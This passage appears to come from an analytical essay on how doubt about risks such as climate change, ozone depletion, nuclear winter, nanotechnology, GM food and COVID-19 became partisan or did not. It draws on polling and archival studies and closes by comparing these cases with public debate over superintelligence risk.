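Climate change is the best-documented case of doubt about a risk becoming a party position. Pollsters have asked Americans about it since 1989, and company archives show what some of the doubters knew in private. The methods for spreading doubt came from the tobacco industry.

### From cigarettes to climate

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York to decide how to answer new research linking smoking to cancer. They hired a public relations firm, and in January 1954 they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to pay for research into smoking and health. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes the strategy that followed. The companies only had to keep the question open, not prove that cigarettes were safe. A tobacco executive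 wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." To sustain that doubt, the companies paid for research into other causes of cancer, promoted well-qualified scientists who had doubts, and pressed journalists to report both sides.

Some of the same scientists went on to dispute other risks. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute research money from 1979. In 1984 he co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that first defended President Reagan's missile-defence plan. By 1989 the institute was arguing that the sun might explain global warming. William Nierenberg, another founder, led a White House review panel on acid rain in the early 1980s. Fred Singer, a physicist on the panel, questioned whether cutting the pollution was worth the cost, and in the 1990s he disputed the evidence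 on second-hand smoke and climate change.

Oreskes and Conway think these men cared more about free markets than money, and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. Their doubt may have been sincere, but it would still count as politicised scepticism in Baum's sense because it was meant to stop regulation.

The tobacco method alone can't explain a partisan divide. Cigarette companies used it for decades, yet Republicans and Democrats don't noticeably disagree today about whether smoking causes cancer.

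### How the parties moved apart

Climate change didn't start as a party issue either. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that warming had begun, and George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, promised to act on the greenhouse effect. As president, Bush signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it with little opposition.

Politicians divided over the environment before voters did. From 1990 on, Republicans in Congress voted for environmental protection less and less often, and the partisan gap in Congress became far wider than the one among the public. Conservative groups began to organise against environmental policy after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which some of them saw as a threat to American sovereignty and economic power.

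The next turning point was the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which required rich countries to limit their emissions but set no limits for China or India. The Senate had voted 95–0 that July against any treaty of this kind, so at first both parties objected. But a Democratic administration signed the protocol anyway, with Vice President Al Gore as its best-known advocate, and the next Republican president, George W. Bush, rejected it in 2001.

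In that year the polling organisation Gallup began to ask whether human activity or natural change was the main cause of rising temperatures. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* compares the first answers with those from March 2026, and also tracks how many people worry "a great deal" about warming:

| Answer | Period | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Partisan gap in points |
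|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly human activity | 2001 | 72% | 59% | 52% | 20 |
| Mainly human activity | 2026 | 90% | 65% | 28% | 62 |
| Worry a great deal | Average, 2009–2016 | 49% | 29% | 15% | 34 |
| Worry a great deal | Average since 2017 | 69% | 45% | 11% | 58 |

Both parties have widened the climate divide, though people often attribute it to Republicans. The gap between Republicans and Democrats on the cause of warming has tripled since 2001, with Republicans accounting for 24 points of the increase and Democrats for 18. The gap on worry widened mostly because Democrats became more worried. Republicans' worry was already low and had little room to fall.

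Belief that humans were causing climate change reached its low point among Americans as a whole in 2010, at 50%. The year before, the House of Representatives had narrowly passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them, with only eight Republican votes. The Senate never voted on it. A deep recession may also have drawn people's attention away from the climate. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary election by a wide margin. His vote to bail out the banks also counted against him, but other Republicans could still see his defeat as a warning against dissenting on climate.

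In 2022, Congress passed the largest climate spending law in American history without a single Republican vote in either chamber. The second Trump administration has since reversed many earlier climate policies. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center poll in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. Pew has asked this question for a decade, and the gap has never been less than 51 points.

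The gap in these polls can also widen because people change parties, not their minds. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, who believe in a human cause at the rates Gallup found in 2001. If 25 of the Republican believers become Democrats, belief drops to 36% among the remaining Republicans and rises to 78% among Democrats. The gap grows from 20 points to 42, although nobody has changed their view of the climate. It is implausible that so many people would switch parties over this one issue, but people have certainly changed parties since 2001, and Gallup's figures can't separate the effect of that from persuasion.

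Republican opinion isn't completely fixed. The share of Republicans who told Gallup that the news exaggerates global warming fell from 78% in 2025 to 71% in 2026, and the share who thought the news underestimates it rose from 6% to 14%. A single national poll includes only a few hundred Republicans, so part of these changes could be due to chance. Many Republicans accept warming while doubting that people cause it. Muhlenberg College (2025) reported that 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence that the planet is getting warmer.

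### Who supplied the doubt?

At least 141 English-language books published between 1972 and 2005 denied or played down environmental problems, including climate change. Of these, 130 (92%) had a clear connection to a conservative think tank, which had published the book, had ties to its author, or both. Only six came out in the 1970s and 14 in the 1980s, but about five times as many came out in the 1990s as in the 1980s. Four-fifths of the books appeared after 1992, which supports the idea that the Rio summit set off an organised response. In 2005, 45 of 50 conservative think tanks with an interest in the environment also published such doubts on their websites.

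Dunlap and Jacques (2013) made a similar count of 108 books that deny human-caused warming in *Climate Change Denial Books and Conservative Think Tanks*. They again found a strong link to conservative think tanks, though it was noticeably weaker among the growing number of self-published books. It seems that by 2010 doubt no longer depended entirely on institutions, since some people would write the books without any help.

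An author's connection to a think tank doesn't show that the think tank bought the author's opinion, because think tanks also recruit people who already agree with them. The counts need a comparison group, because many books that warn of environmental disaster might be written by people with ties to environmental organisations. A list of books can't show how many voters they persuaded.

Company records are better evidence that some public doubt was insincere. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from the oil company Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 forecasts of global temperature, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside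 research.

The three researchers compared each forecast with the temperatures measured afterward, up to 2019. They called a forecast accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain its difference from the measured trend. Ten of the 16 were accurate. Some documents gave several forecasts for different levels of emissions, and if each graph or table counts once, ten of 12 were accurate. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matched, within the margin of error, the average of academic and government models from the same period.

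A temperature forecast can fail because its author misjudged future emissions, even if the climate science behind it was right. A second test therefore compared the warming with the extra heat that the greenhouse gases would trap. For carbon dioxide, the extra heat in watts per square metre is approximately

5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

so a doubling adds about 3.7. Dividing a forecast's warming by its extra heat and multiplying by 3.7 gives the warming it implies for a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 12 of the 16 forecasts agreed with what happened.

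In public, the company's leaders said that nobody could make such forecasts. Lee Raymond, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote in 2000 that the science was not good enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still emphasising uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

Supran and colleagues conclude that ExxonMobil knew as much as academic scientists did and worked to deny it. The claim about what the company knew is well supported, but the accuracy of its forecasts could be judged only partly at the time. Raymond couldn't have known in 2000 that they would match the temperatures of 2019, but he could have known that his own scientists took them seriously and that outside researchers agreed, which is enough to make his statement misleading. The company had made some of this research public, since five of the 12 documents were papers in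 scientific journals.

The researchers aren't neutral. Oreskes also co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, and she and Supran have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in such companies. ExxonMobil has long denied that it misled the public. But the documents are public, so a critic can redo the calculations.

This is about as direct as evidence of politicised scepticism is likely to get. It still doesn't explain why the doubt worked on only one party, since Democrats could read Raymond's statements too.

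### Warnings from the wrong party

Party cues may explain why doubt about climate change became partisan, and the most important cues may have come from Democrats. Republicans could have become doubtful because Democrats kept telling them that climate change was a crisis. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that this is much of what happened.

Researchers combined nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate doubt yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They used software to track news coverage over the same years, including what politicians from each party said. Changes in doubt, including among Republicans, went together with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. The researchers also tested party messages in an experiment with 3,000 Americans, and the results supported the idea that these messages were a cause of the changes in doubt.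 The participants came from a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they weren't typical of the country.

An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a research centre often critical of mainstream environmentalism, uses this idea to challenge the explanation that blames industry-funded denial. It argues that conservative news outlets had a much more mixed record on climate than people assume, and that Republicans overwhelmingly heard warnings and calls for action from politicians they opposed.

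The timing makes this hard to prove. Democrats talk most about the climate when a treaty or a bill is near, which is also when industry has the most reason to spend money and when voters hear the most about the cost. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that lawmakers' attention to climate change followed news stories and outside events. Anything that made Democrats talk about the climate could also have affected Republican voters directly. The experiment avoids this problem, but it can only show that such cues have some effect, not that they produced most of a divide that took decades to form.

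Democrats seem to react to their opponents in the same way. *Backlash or reinforcement?* examined opinion around Donald Trump's first inauguration in 2017 and found that belief in climate change strengthened among Democrats and independents after he took office, but hardly changed among Republicans. This fits Gallup's figures, which show Democratic worry averaging 20 points higher since 2017 than before. Some of that could be a reasonable response to a government that was doing less about the problem, but Trump's opinion was not evidence about the climate.

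The news media may influence people's views on climate change less than the people around them do. Jan Magnus, an econometrician in Amsterdam, and his colleagues built a statistical model of American climate opinion in which social pressure matters much more than news coverage. When they simulated a country where all news was right-wing, concern about the climate in Democratic counties rose slightly. Nobody has observed such a country, so the exact result isn't very reliable, but it agrees with Kahan's argument that people care most about what those around them think.

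The finding suggests that some warnings about climate change should come from Republicans. It doesn't mean Democrats should have said nothing, because somebody had to propose a policy and the warnings were largely right.

### The part that remedies played

Dislike of the remedies, or solution aversion, also fits the timing, since doubt grew around Rio, Kyoto and the 2009 bill, when the remedies were most prominent. Conservatives had practical reasons to dispute the problem itself, too. When Reagan tried to weaken environmental rules in the early 1980s, he met a public backlash, and his allies learned that it was safer to question how serious the problems were. Attacks on science often came with opposition to regulation. Between 1995 and 2000, 84% of the online news articles that used the phrase "junk science" carried a message against regulation.

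Dislike of a remedy can also develop after the parties have divided over the issue. Capping pollution and trading permits had Republican support in 1990, when the first President Bush signed a law that used this approach against acid rain. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, proposed the same for greenhouse gases. By 2010, most Republican politicians opposed it. The policy had changed much less than Republican support for it, so here aversion to the remedy looks more like a result of party cues than a separate cause.

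Probably none of these explanations is enough on its own. Industry and think tanks can explain where the arguments came from, and an older dislike of regulation can explain why they appealed to conservatives. Party cues are the best explanation of why ordinary voters, most of whom never read a sceptical book or a treaty, ended up on opposite sides. The evidence is strongest on what ExxonMobil's scientists knew, and much weaker on how far any of these causes changed public opinion.

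### Conservatives in other countries

Doubt about human-caused climate change is linked to conservative politics much more strongly in the United States than in other countries on average, which suggests that conservative values alone don't explain it. In spring 2016, researchers asked more than 5,000 people in 25 countries and territories about their politics and the causes of climate change. In the United States, the correlation between being on the political right and doubting human-caused warming was 0.44, so people's place on the left–right scale accounted for about 19% of the variation in doubt. The correlation was 0.30 in Australia, 0.16 in Canada and 0.08 in Britain. Across the 24 places outside the United States, it averaged about 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

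The survey also measured conservatism, individualism, acceptance of hierarchy and belief in conspiracy theories. All five measures were more strongly linked to climate doubt in the United States than in any other country, and only there were all five links statistically reliable. About three-quarters of the tests across all the countries showed no reliable link.

Each national sample had only around 160 people after the researchers removed inattentive respondents, so Britain's true figure could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.25. Even 0.25 is well below the American estimate. The survey also asked only about the cause of warming, so it would have missed people who accept the cause but doubt the danger or the remedy.

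Political views predicted doubt more strongly in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. This held for four of the five measures; the exception was conspiracy beliefs. One explanation is that fossil fuel companies are more powerful in such countries and have more reason to spread doubt. Another is that people there would have to give up more, so the remedies appeal to them less. Emissions are also correlated with wealth and many other factors, and 25 countries are too few to tell which explanation is right.

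Conservatives in Britain and Germany had access to the same science as those in Texas, and their governments also proposed taxes and regulations. A general conservative dislike of regulation therefore can't be enough to explain why doubt is greater in America. Something about American politics turned that dislike into disbelief, and organised interests and party leaders are both plausible causes. Americans also wrote or edited 110 of the 141 sceptical books, and many of the foreign ones had links to American think tanks. However, the search for these books was limited to English, which probably favoured American titles.

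### Stronger evidence, wider gap

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, said in 2001 that people were "likely" to have caused most of the recent warming. It said "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. Over the same period, the share of Republicans who blamed warming on human activity fell by almost half.

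A widening gap alone would prove little, since the worrier and the doubter in the earlier example also moved apart for a while, even though both became more worried. But shared evidence, read in the same way, can't make one group more confident of a claim and the other less. Either many Republicans read the evidence differently or trusted other sources, or the party's membership changed. Each of these explanations connects belief about the climate to party.

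Doubt about climate change lasted, and grew in one party, even as scientists repeatedly tested the central claim and the results kept pointing the same way. Doubt can therefore survive even when a question is testable. But most voters can't test the claim themselves, because they can't measure the planet's temperature or check a model. They rely on somebody who can, and stronger evidence reaches them only through people they trust. Parts of the dispute also remain hard for anyone to test, such as how much damage a given amount of warming will do and whether a particular policy is worth its cost.

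Evidence can still matter. Belief in a human cause of climate change rose among Democrats and, more modestly, among independents. Persistent doubt about an untested risk need not be political, because weak evidence leaves much more room for honest doubt.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The largest difference between climate change and superintelligence is the physics, as Baum pointed out. Fairly simple models from the 1980s produced climate forecasts that came true, and nothing comparable exists for superintelligence. A person who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous has no equivalent of the IPCC's findings to explain away, so calling that person a "denier" assumes stronger evidence than exists. People who are alarmed about superintelligence can't claim the authority of climate science for their forecasts either.

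Climate science also had many experts outside the industry who could estimate the warming without Exxon's help. Outsiders who study AI depend more on what companies disclose, so they might take longer to notice if a company misrepresented what it knew.

Independent experts may not be able to settle a dispute between parties. In an October 2025 poll of 5,111 Americans, reported by The Spokesman-Review, 90% of Democrats but only 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The gap is considerably wider than it was before the COVID-19 pandemic. A scientific panel reporting on AI today would probably start with less trust from Republicans than the first climate panels did, whatever it concluded.

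People can also measure warming and compare the global temperature record, which gets longer every year, with old forecasts. There is no equivalent measure of the danger from AI, though the climate case suggests that measurement does less to settle disagreement than one would hope. In the Muhlenberg College survey, about eight in ten Democrats said they had felt the effects of climate change, compared with a third of Republicans. Some of that gap may reflect differences in where they live.

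The comparison is also weak on the industry's role. Oil, coal and car companies lobbied together against the Kyoto Protocol through the Global Climate Coalition, though BP and Shell had left by 1998. No oil executive of the 1980s publicly warned that his product might end human life, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction that Marcus declined to sign. People who trust those companies have heard both alarm and reassurance from them, which should make it harder for doubt to become the industry's message. A company can still accept the danger in public while lobbying against every specific rule, and then the doubt to watch for is about the remedy rather than the danger.

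The ExxonMobil research suggests that researchers could test AI companies' sincerity by comparing their internal records with their public statements. If the records showed that a company privately expected serious harm while its executives called the worry silly, that would be strong evidence of politicised doubt. Evidence of politicised alarm would be equally strong if executives had warned of catastrophe in public, perhaps to attract investors or to win rules that kept out smaller rivals, while the records showed they thought it absurd. Public statements alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases from honest disagreement inside a company.

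Climate policy also burdens ordinary people more than safety testing for a few AI companies would. A carbon tax raises the price of fuel, and closing a coal mine puts people in the town out of work. Most voters would not notice any burden from safety testing, so they have less reason to doubt the risks of AI because they dislike the remedy. A ban on more capable systems would give them more reason, particularly if they already depend on AI at work or hope that it will cure a disease.

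The comparison between climate change and AI holds best for party leaders' influence on voters. Voters have to rely on others to judge AI even more than they did to judge climate change, and on both issues politicians could divide over old arguments about business and regulation.

The climate case also shows that a partisan divide can take many years to appear. In 2001, thirteen years after Hansen's testimony and more than three years after Kyoto, most Republicans still told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of warming. The gap between the parties was 20 points, and an observer could reasonably have expected it to close as the science improved. A small partisan gap on AI in its first few years as a public issue would therefore be weak evidence that the gap will stay small.

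## Why did doubt harden in some other disputes and not in others?

Climate change is only one case, so it can't show which of its features made doubt partisan. The disputes over ozone depletion, nuclear winter, nanotechnology, genetically modified food and COVID-19 are useful comparisons because they differ in how well anyone could test the claimed danger and in how they ended.

### Ozone depletion

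In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, so more people would get skin cancer. Because the reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, a single atom could destroy a great many ozone molecules. Measurements had already suggested that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, but nobody had yet observed the predicted ozone loss.

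DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had more than half of American capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) says the company helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the campaign group EIA, quotes a DuPont advertisement from 1975: "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed." One trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

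CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because cheaper propellants existed. The manufacturer Johnson Wax gave them up in 1975, other companies followed, and the United States banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. Later estimates gave doubters who had asked for more facts in 1975 reason to feel vindicated. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but its reports of 1982 and 1983 put the loss at 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

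In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring since at least 1981. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and the scientists blamed CFCs before anyone had proved the connection. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence and concluded that growing CFC production would seriously deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tested. By September the company supported international limits.

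DuPont also stood to gain from the limits. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, while the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. Customers wouldn't pay those prices as long as they could buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to limit CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont changed its position because of this interest, the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

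Some sceptics went further and claimed that the producers had invented the ozone problem to sell substitutes. This is hard to believe of DuPont, which had spent a decade disputing the problem. Its Richard Heckert was still denying that the evidence called for dramatic cuts in a 1988 letter to the Senate, written after the treaty and quoted by OpenMind. But the sceptics were right that a company can profit from alarm about a risk as well as from doubt about it.

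President Reagan's cabinet was divided over a treaty to protect the ozone layer. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2024), Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies reopened basic questions about the science of CFCs in early 1987, when negotiations were well under way. One White House memo raised a political concern rather than a scientific one, warning that the administration could find itself allied with Germany's Green Party.

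Reagan's economic advisers were sceptical of regulation at first, but in May 1987 they calculated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 990,000 American deaths, with benefits worth roughly 100 times the cost. At that ratio, the policy was worthwhile even if the science had little more than a 1% chance of being right. A further 30% cut would prevent about 79,000 more deaths, and it also appeared justified to the advisers.

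In June Reagan sided with the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency on every disputed point. His reasons are uncertain, but the economic analysis and the persistence of his secretary of state, George Shultz, probably helped. The Iran–Contra scandal had also weakened conservatives in the administration.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. Research flights through the ozone hole produced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, but the results came out shortly after the signing. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*. By 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the substances the treaty controls, and the ozone layer was on course to recover.

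Andersen and colleagues, who took part in the process, say the sceptics had little effect because trusted scientists worked hard to explain their findings to companies and governments. That can't be the whole explanation, since climate scientists have done the same. One difference is that coal companies had nothing comparable to DuPont's substitutes to sell.

Republican voters also received few signals that doubting the ozone problem was their side's position. The White House chose not to publicise Reagan's decision to overrule his colleagues. Some of the quarrel reached the press, but most voters saw a Republican president praising the treaty.

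The treaty became more divisive when its purpose changed. To slow global warming, the Kigali Amendment of 2016 limits the gases that replaced CFCs. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Kigali Amendment Offers Little Benefit to the Climate* urged the Senate to reject it if the costs to the economy outweighed the benefits. The Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

### Nuclear winter

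Five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, predicted in 1983 that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool much of the Earth for months. Nobody can test this prediction by experiment. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, break the forecast into steps: which weapons explode where, what burns, how much smoke it makes, how high the smoke rises and how it spreads.

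Errors in these steps multiply. If the amount of material burned, the smoke from each tonne and the share of smoke that reaches the stratosphere could each be half or double the best estimate, the smoke in the stratosphere could be anything from an eighth of the best estimate to eight times it. Some models in the 1980s predicted severe cooling and others much less.

The nuclear winter forecast appeared in the same year that Reagan announced his missile defence plan, and the historians Oreskes and Conway connect the attacks on the forecast to the defence of that plan. If even a limited nuclear war could cause a global disaster, a shield that stopped 90% of the missiles might not be good enough. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) presented the forecast as another case of inconclusive science put to political use. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts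 that scientists complained as well, some because they resented Sagan for using his fame to campaign.

Martin (1988) argued in *Nuclear winter* that political interests seemed to have influenced both some of the models' assumptions and the criticisms of them. Critics of the arms race used the forecast of nuclear winter to argue against it. The Defense Department, which Congress had ordered to review the research, concluded in 1985 that the possibility of climate effects only strengthened the existing policy of preventing war through deterrence. People could accept the forecast without giving up the policy they already preferred.

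In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, which seemed to offer a partial test of the theory of nuclear winter. Sagan and two other scientists used the theory to predict what the smoke would do, according to Discover (1992). In their original work, they had expected only 10–25% of the smoke from a nuclear war to wash out of the air. Fred Singer, the physicist who also disputed acid rain and climate change, debated Sagan on television and later wrote for the Independent Institute that the Kuwaiti smoke had rained out within days. He called the theory "politics disguised as science".

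The Kuwaiti oil fires were a real but weak test of nuclear winter, because burning wells in a desert are different from burning cities. Suppose someone gave the theory a 50% chance of being right, and thought the smoke had a 70% chance of spreading widely if the theory was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. When the smoke didn't spread widely, they should have lowered their estimate to about 27%. Sagan had used the theory to predict the fires' effects, so he could hardly say that they had no bearing on it, but Singer couldn't treat them as a refutation either.

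Research on nuclear winter had almost stopped until it revived in 2007, when scientists predicted global effects from a much smaller nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Most later studies supported this prediction, but one from Los Alamos National Laboratory found almost no effect on the climate. Scouras and colleagues consider the science unresolved. They attribute the earlier loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, and partly to the lack of practical remedies, the mixing of science with politics and the difficulty of resolving the uncertainties.

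Doubters of nuclear winter never won the scientific argument, and doubt doesn't seem to have become a lasting mark of party membership. There is little evidence about voters, though, and Scouras and colleagues left public reactions out of their review. Most people may have stopped thinking about nuclear winter when they stopped expecting a nuclear war.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making things at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might multiply out of control. Many scientists in the field distanced themselves from this idea. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines couldn't work, and in a published exchange in 2003 he accused Drexler of frightening children.

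Smalley may have been right about the chemistry, but he had also urged Congress to fund nanotechnology, so he had a reason to distance the field from talk of catastrophe. Researchers could test particular nanomaterials for toxicity, but they couldn't test machines that nobody knew how to build.

Most Americans knew very little about the subject. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 1,862 of them in December 2006, and more than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, although about 90% still had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. About 1,500 participants read only a short definition. Another 350 or so also read a paragraph about possible benefits and one about possible risks. Everyone then compared the two on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh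 the risks):

| Group | Average with definition only | Average with information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

In an experiment later published in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the same balanced information made people with different values disagree, although the shifts were small. The gap between the parties was smaller still, at 0.12 points, and could be due to chance. The experiment was therefore good evidence that nanotechnology could divide people by values, but not that it would divide them by party.

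Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, concluded that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, though they thought people could prevent it. They urged every major nanotechnology funding programme to include research on risk communication, Kahan's own subject. The forecast may have been sincere, but the alarm could have benefited the people raising it.

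The division they feared hasn't appeared, at least in the national survey data that Drummond and Fischhoff analysed. Another of Kahan's experiments suggests why. When participants read arguments from invented experts, they tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When experts with different values appeared on both sides, participants' views tended to converge. So people's values alone didn't determine which side they took. They also needed to see who was on each side, and no prominent politician did much to show them that on nanotechnology.

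### Genetically modified food

In the dispute over genetically modified (GM) food, the industry defended its product's safety and campaigners doubted it. Critics claimed that GM food might harm people's health, that the crops might damage the environment, and that a few seed companies would control farming. Researchers could test the health claim with feeding studies, and American farmers have grown GM crops on a large scale since 1996, so any large and rapid harm to consumers should have appeared by now. Slow or rare harms are harder to rule out, and experiments can't settle whether seed companies have too much power.

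Both sides of the dispute over GM food had organised interests. Seed companies gained if people trusted the technology, while organic food producers could gain if people feared it. The argument has been bitter and has lasted decades, particularly in Europe. Yet Drummond and Fischhoff found no political divide on GM food. In 2016 Congress passed a national law requiring labels on GM food, with votes from both parties.

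Suspicion of GM food may appeal to the left as an objection to corporate power and to the right as an objection to interference with nature, so neither party would gain much by adopting the cause. Worried shoppers can also buy something else without waiting for a law. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against each other for GM food.

The case of GM organisms also weakens the 2009 forecast about nanotechnology, because Kahan and Rejeski used it as an example of the path to avoid. They were right that the conflict was intense, but opponents can hold back a technology without the public dividing along political lines, and the two outcomes may have different causes.

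### COVID-19

American political parties had already divided over COVID-19 when Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, surveyed 3,000 American adults on 20–23 March 2020, about a week after President Trump declared a national emergency. Evidence should have had a good chance of settling this dispute, because people were dying in large numbers within weeks and anyone could follow the count.

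About 85% of people said they were washing their hands more, and 77% said they were avoiding gatherings. But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report taking precautions, by 17 percentage points for avoiding contact with others, 12 for avoiding gatherings and 9 for washing their hands more often. These figures adjust for differences in age, sex, race, marital status, income, education and place of residence. The equivalent gap in avoiding contact between college and high-school graduates was only 3 points, with college graduates slightly less cautious.

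The partisan gaps remained when Gadarian and colleagues accounted for cases and deaths in each person's county, which suggests Democrats were not more careful simply because they lived where the disease was spreading. The gaps also remained when they accounted for local rules and for how much right-wing news people followed. Across 38 questions about behaviour, worries and policy, a statistical procedure for choosing useful predictors picked being a Democrat 31 times and having only a high-school education, the next most frequent choice, 17 times.

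Gadarian and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't show that party caused the differences. Some Democrats may also have exaggerated their caution, and some Republicans may have understated theirs, to signal which side they were on. But studies of people's physical movements found similar gaps, so misreporting can't explain all of the differences.

From the start, Trump and his administration compared the virus to seasonal flu and said it was under control, while Democratic leaders emphasised the danger to health. But Republican supporters didn't reject every precaution. They were more supportive than Democrats of restrictions on international travel, and less supportive of having the government pay for testing and treatment. Each party's supporters preferred remedies they might have liked anyway.

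Earlier outbreaks suggest that Republicans aren't always less worried about disease than Democrats. When Barack Obama was president, they were more concerned than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, but less likely to get vaccinated against swine flu. Distrust of the president could explain both. A Republican who thought Obama incompetent had reason to fear that Ebola would spread and to be wary of a vaccine his government recommended.

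A president can also fail to persuade his own supporters. In September 2020, when Trump was promising a vaccine, 48% of Republicans said they would accept one, compared with 80% of Democrats, according to *A Social Cognitive Theory Approach to Understanding Parental Attitudes*. A month later, 19% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought the virus was a severe threat to health. Republicans who had accepted the earlier message that the disease was mild had less reason to want protection from it.

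*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) used smartphone locations and 13,334 survey responses, and found that the gap persisted as deaths mounted from April 2020 to February 2021, even among people at higher risk of dying. This is more evidence against the idea that people abandon their group's view when being wrong could seriously harm them.

The death count showed that Covid-19 was dangerous, but not whether closing schools or restaurants was worth the harm this did. Someone could accept the count and still doubt the closures, and people disagreed about some of the measures long after they could see the danger.

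### Which conditions recur?

The table below adds climate change to the five disputes:

| Dispute | Testability of the danger | Cost of the remedy | Organised interest | Party cues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Partial at first, much better from 1985 | Low for most people | Producers doubted, then supported limits | Reagan and both parties in the Senate supported the treaty | Treaty, no lasting party split |
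| Nuclear winter | No direct test | High for military strategy, low in daily life | Supporters and critics of the arms race | Some, mostly about weapons | Unresolved, interest faded |
| Nanotechnology | Good for materials, none for self-copying machines | Low, with few limits proposed | Researchers seeking funds | Very weak | No party split |
| GM food | Good for large health effects, weaker for slow ones | Low for most shoppers | Seed companies against campaigners and organic producers | Weak and mixed | Long conflict, little party division |
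| COVID-19 | Harm visible within weeks, remedies harder to test | High for nearly everyone | Many businesses, no single industry | Strong and opposed | Party split within weeks, which lasted |
| Climate change | Good for warming, weaker for future damage | High across the economy | Fossil fuel companies and think tanks | Strong and opposed | Wide party split |

Doubt hardened along party lines over COVID-19 and climate change, where party leaders publicly took opposite sides and the remedies demanded a lot from ordinary people. Those remedies also raised old partisan arguments about business, borders and the power of government. The ozone treaty demanded much less. According to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, an industry group expected it to cost the United States at least $1 billion by 2000, which is about $4 per American.

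Doubt hardened in the two disputes where the danger was easier to test, but not in those over nuclear winter or nanotechnology. Evidence probably doesn't cause party division. A more likely explanation is that parties fight over problems voters have noticed, and people notice a problem when something measurable is happening. A purely hypothetical danger may stay out of party politics because few voters think about it.

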